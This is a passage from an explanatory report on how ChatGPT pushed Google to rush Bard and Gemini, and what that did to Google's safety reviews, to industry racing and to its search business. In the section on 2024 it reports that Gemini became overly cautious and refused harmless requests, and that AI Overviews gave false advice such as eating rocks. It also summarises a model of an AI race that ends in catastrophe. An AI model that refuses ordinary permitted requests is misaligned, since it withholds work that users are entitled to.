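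None of the press investigations names a user whom Bard injured. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, lists Bloomberg's report under Bard's telescope error in the promotional video, not under a physical injury. In April 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that people could easily trick the released version of Bard into producing misinformation (Meyer, 2023, *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up*). This was also a test, so it does not show how many people read or believed such answers.

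The lack of a known victim is only modestly reassuring, since people who follow bad advice from a chatbot may never report it. It also doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because they were assessing whether Bard was ready, and a product can be unready without hurting anyone in its first months.

### More reviews, and a divided team

Google's strongest evidence that the rush did not weaken its checks is the number of reviews it conducted. According to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company more than doubled its reviews that year, to over 500, and reviewed every project involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other media. If so, the rush closed the biggest gap in the old system, which let most teams skip review.

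The total is weak evidence of how thorough the reviews were. Five hundred reviews a year is about two every working day, for a group of roughly 30 people that had once spent months on a product. Google wrote that its company-wide launch process now assessed early designs and that teams could use filters or further work on the model to fix the problems it found. This was a sensible way to handle more products, and it resembles the plan in the slides to have teams do more of their own checking.

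In January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split the group, moving 90% of the staff to Trust and Safety and leaving the rest where they were. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the move put the team at the centre of established safety work and would strengthen it, but declined to explain who would handle the reviews. Dave spoke to four people familiar with the changes, and some said nobody had told them who would do so. Google DeepMind, formed by merging Google's two main AI research groups, already had its own council to review the most advanced models, including Gemini.

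### The failures of 2024

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after the chatbot produced historical scenes with an implausible mix of ethnicities, including images of Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

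The former employee who spoke to Fox Business blamed shortcuts and said that Google had stopped caring about fairness. Raghavan's explanation suggests almost the opposite, that Google made a clumsy attempt at fairness which nobody had tested properly on ordinary historical requests. Either way, Google had become more willing to release image generators. In 2022 it at first would not let its own testers generate images of people, but in 2023 it agreed to make photorealistic images of people available with strict testing and guardrails, saying that small businesses and creators would benefit.

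In May 2024, the newly launched AI Overviews in Google's search results showed some users advice to cook with glue and eat rocks. Google said that some of the screenshots were fake and that others came from subjects on which the web held little good information. It also said it had found a violation of its content policy in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure counts policy violations, whereas people were complaining about false answers.

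Liz Reid, the head of search, told employees soon afterwards that it was important not to "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". Goodwin's *Head of Google Search* took the remarks from a CNBC report. Reid also called for extensive testing, but said that Google would not always find every problem and would have to respond when problems appeared.

The failures alone are weak evidence that the code red did lasting damage to Google's checks. The company also made serious mistakes under the old system, as in 2015, when its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Showing that releases had become less safe would require comparing failure rates before and after the code red, and there were hardly any comparable products before it. Reid's statement is better evidence, because she was describing a policy. In January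 2023 Google planned to hold chatbot search to its strictest standard, but sixteen months later Reid, the head of search, was defending the release of features that would sometimes go wrong.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to loosen restrictions further. In a 2025 note to AI researchers at Google DeepMind, he complained that the company's products were "overrun with filters and punts" and said that it "can't keep building nanny products". Brin's only formal role was his board seat, so the note was not company policy, but few researchers would have treated it as just another opinion.

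### Release checks since 2025

Google now writes on its policy site that responsible deployment is "not a single event" and runs from the earliest research to monitoring after launch. Its latest Responsible AI Progress Report, dated February 2026 in Google's *Our views on AI Policy*, describes several layers of oversight. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* lists automated attacks on the models and expert reviews among the tests. These are Google's descriptions of its own work, and monitoring after launch can catch a problem only after the public has encountered it.

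For its most capable models, Google also has a Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. The framework lists abilities that could allow severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google commits to testing for these abilities and adding protections when a model comes close to having them. Outsiders learn the results mainly from model cards, the summaries of tests and safety findings that Google publishes.

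The timing of these cards led to a dispute in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published its model card about three weeks later. The company explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental, and said it had already tested the model for safety. Gennai had used the same word in 2023 to explain why reviewers had no say over Bard's launch. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

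## Did the episode speed up a race between AI companies?

ChatGPT made Google hurry, but Microsoft and OpenAI were already hurrying before Google declared its code red. There is little evidence that Google's response made either of them go faster in 2023. There is stronger evidence that Google sped up OpenAI in December 2025, when Google's progress led OpenAI to declare its own code red. Racing here means developing or releasing something sooner than a company otherwise would because it fears a rival will get there first, so two companies working on the same product at the same time are not necessarily racing.

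### How much did Google speed up?

Pichai estimated at Dreamforce that ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by a few months. That may be too low, because Google had already held back Meena and LaMDA for years and could easily have waited more than a few extra months without ChatGPT.

Google also became more secretive about its research. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean had told his staff at a February meeting that Google would share AI papers only after it had turned the work into products. The report relied on two people who knew about the meeting. Competition is the obvious cause, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Google's published transformer design.

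Google had already blocked papers for other reasons before the code red added a commercial reason to keep research inside the company. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a mathematical argument that the biggest models are more vulnerable to attack and more likely to expose private data. He published it through his university and resigned the following year, citing "research censorship", according to a New York Times report republished by Communications Today.

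In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory built the Gemini models, which Google first released that December and which later replaced the models behind Bard. James Manyika, a senior vice president, told WIRED for its 2025 history that he had suggested bringing the laboratories together months before ChatGPT appeared. He said he had advised Pichai that Google's hesitation was not serving it well, and that the two laboratories should be working together instead of using scarce computing power for different goals. Manyika gave this account in hindsight, and it reflects well on him, but the duplication was real, and ChatGPT probably determined when Google dealt with it.

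Capital spending is the weakest evidence that the code red itself sped Google up, although its numbers are the most dramatic. Alphabet's accounts show about $31 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, so spending barely rose in the year after the code red. It reached $91 billion in 2025. Alphabet first planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026 and had raised that to $195–205 billion by July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). The quarterly figures in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) add up to $132 billion for the first nine months.

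Much of this money pays for computers that Google rents to other companies. SiliconANGLE reported that Google's cloud business had a $514 billion backlog of orders, and that the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, blamed a capacity shortage on strong demand from cloud customers and from within Google. Some of those customers are rivals. In the Hard Fork interview *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (May 2026), Pichai defended selling Google's AI chips to competitors and said that researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, helped Google improve the next generation by using the chips. ChatGPT helped create this demand for computing, but meeting it is different from rushing to release a chatbot.

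### Microsoft's head start

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022 Satya Nadella, its chief executive, tested OpenAI's newest model by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters. "It worked like a charm," he said later. He decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt it, according to the report in Communications Today. Google's code red came months later, so it cannot have caused Microsoft's push.

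Nadella wanted Google to react. When he introduced the new Bing in February 2023, he told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". This is unusually direct evidence that Microsoft was trying to provoke a competitor.

Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, felt the pressure too. In March 2023 he wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". Google had announced Bard by then, so its response may have added to his urgency, but he does not mention Google in the passages the New York Times quoted.

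His prediction did not work out well for Microsoft, whose chatbot was released about six weeks before Bard. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the antitrust ruling on what Google must do to restore competition in search, includes OpenAI's estimates of the US chatbot market for December 2024. ChatGPT had about 85%, Gemini 7% and Anthropic's Claude 3%, with Microsoft's Copilot and the startup Perplexity sharing the rest. Microsoft had gained little from releasing its chatbot a few weeks before Google, while OpenAI had clearly benefited a lot from its early start.

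### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into its search engine and many other products the same day. About two weeks later, on 1 December, Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff to put more resources into ChatGPT. Goldman, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans. According to The Wall Street Journal's account of the memo, the delayed projects also included shopping and health agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

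Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought this model, GPT-5.2, forward from later in December. When OpenAI released it on 11 December, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the extra resources had helped but the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. It is fairly certain that Google's progress changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but the claim that it changed a release date comes from unnamed sources, and Simo partly denied it.

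Other AI companies besides OpenAI were also worried about Google. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* reported that when the outlet privately asked top AI executives which American rival they feared most, all of them named Google. Six months later, Google was under pressure again. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, where a model works through long programming tasks by itself, and that in this field "30 to 60 days look like 5 years".

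### Why careful companies hurry

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies can end up releasing products sooner than either would like. If both test their chatbots for longer, each gets a benefit of 8. If both release now, each gets 5, because faulty products lose them trust. If only one releases now, it gets 10 and the other gets 2.

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. If its rival waits, it gets 10 by releasing instead of 8, and if its rival releases, it gets 5 instead of 2. So both release and get 5, although each would get 8 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One company's good intentions don't solve it, because a company that waits alone gets the worst result.

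The example leaves out that an established company has more to lose from a bad release than a startup does, which mattered to Google. Suppose the damage to its reputation from haste lowers Google's payoff by a further 2.5. Releasing alone is now worth 7.5, so Google prefers to wait as long as its rival waits. Once the rival has released, though, hurrying is worth 2.5 and waiting only 2. Such a company holds back for years and then rushes as soon as someone else goes first, which fairly describes what Google did with LaMDA and Bard. A startup with little reputation to lose still does better by releasing first.

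The fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's telescope error suggests that haste can be very costly. But if investors were reacting to how far Google seemed to be behind Microsoft, the fall gave Google a reason to move even faster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with higher stakes, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions helps a team get ahead. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing to a rival.

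When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous if it did, so it also expects to lose ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams (*n*) and more enmity (*e*) both lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

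Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), so a closer race is more dangerous. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Where skill matters little and enmity is low, making everyone's capability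 public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

This model of a race partly fits the chatbot business. ChatGPT showed Google what a rival could do, and Google's staff soon compared its answers to riddles with LaMDA's. The race was also close by 2025. Sissie Hsiao, who had led the work on Bard, testified that no AI model ever showed "a significant lead over the others", according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which also found that there had been many new entrants. But the model assumes that the race ends with one winner, while chatbot companies release a new version every few months and can correct mistakes in the next. It therefore applies better to a future race to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe than to the launch of Bard.

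### Did caution fall across the industry?

The best evidence concerns only Google and Microsoft. Google sped up its reviews and accepted more risk. Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. That October, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team, one of its largest groups working on technology ethics, to other parts of the company. It laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023, after they documented worries that Bing's users could become dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a person.

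Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, and that six years of such work had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Disbanding one team does not by itself show that Microsoft had become careless. The October reorganisation also came before ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT's success nor Google's alarm can explain it. The 15 current and former employees who spoke to the New York Times described a greater willingness to take risks at these two companies, which does not establish the same for the rest of the industry.

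Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, but that Microsoft's challenge to its search business had since pulled it into a competition that might be impossible to stop. Some readers took this as an attack on Google. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He seems to have blamed the competition rather than any one company, which would make the two statements compatible.

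In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They warned of an "out-of-control race" and asked the laboratories to agree on shared safety rules overseen by outside experts, as Fortune (2023) reported. The pause would not have kept Bard off the market, because Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA and the proposal covered only the training of stronger models.

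Pichai replied on Hard Fork that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. When asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he said that this was within the "spectrum of possibilities". In the two-company example, he is right that pausing alone is a bad choice. But the letter asked every laboratory to stop and called on governments to step in if they would not, so his objection was an argument for regulation. Google could still have offered to pause if its rivals did the same.

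He returned to the subject in *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, when the hosts asked what Google would do once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," he said. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that responsible laboratories would consult people outside their companies. He was talking about a stage he thought the industry had not reached, and he did not say what would make a laboratory slow down when it got there.

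### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one very strong system released suddenly. It wrote in a February 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that gradual release gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. Events in the months after ChatGPT's release lend this some support. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and President Joe Biden said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. LaMDA had provoked no comparable reaction while Google mostly withheld it from the public.

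The argument is a good reason to let the public try weak systems, but not to shorten the tests before release. It fits Bard's small model and cautious label reasonably well, but it doesn't justify removing two reviewers' recommendation against the launch.

Competition also seems to have improved Google's products. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reported that Gemini's regular users had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. The technology newsletter Big Technology argued that Google moved faster in 2025 than before while making fewer embarrassing mistakes. But people inside the company credited this to Pichai's tone after the failures of 2024, when he called Gemini's historical pictures "completely unacceptable" in a memo. If they are right, competition made Google faster, but the company needed public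 embarrassment before it became careful again.

### What happened to Google's search business

The loss Google feared in December 2022 has not happened. In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that no rival had taken search share from Google and no new competitor had entered the market, although tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to search for. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google tracks how many searches its own chatbot diverts, and Hsiao testified that the number was not significant. People also rarely used chatbots for shopping queries, the kind advertisers pay for, though the court noted that AI companies were trying to change that.

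Google has meanwhile made search more like a chatbot. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) described a new search box that takes short queries but can expand for longer conversations. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, the conversational version of search, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July.

Search revenue is still growing, though more slowly than at the start of the year. It rose 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026), 17% in the second, and 12% in the third, to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Pichai said the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

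*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad clicks rose 8% in that quarter, down from 11% over the first nine months, and that the price per click rose 4%. Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in revenue. If queries grew by more than 8%, the average query now produces fewer ad clicks than a year ago, which is the effect Amr Awadallah predicted in 2022. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because Google did not say how much queries grew.

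Search profits also no longer cover Google's investment in AI. In the same quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and equipment, about $12 billion more than the operating profit of the division that contains search and YouTube. Rijo calculated that the spending was 121% of the cash the whole company generated. Alphabet also issued $28.7 billion in debt and sold $12.4 billion in new shares. Cloud customers will pay for much of the new equipment if they follow through on their orders.
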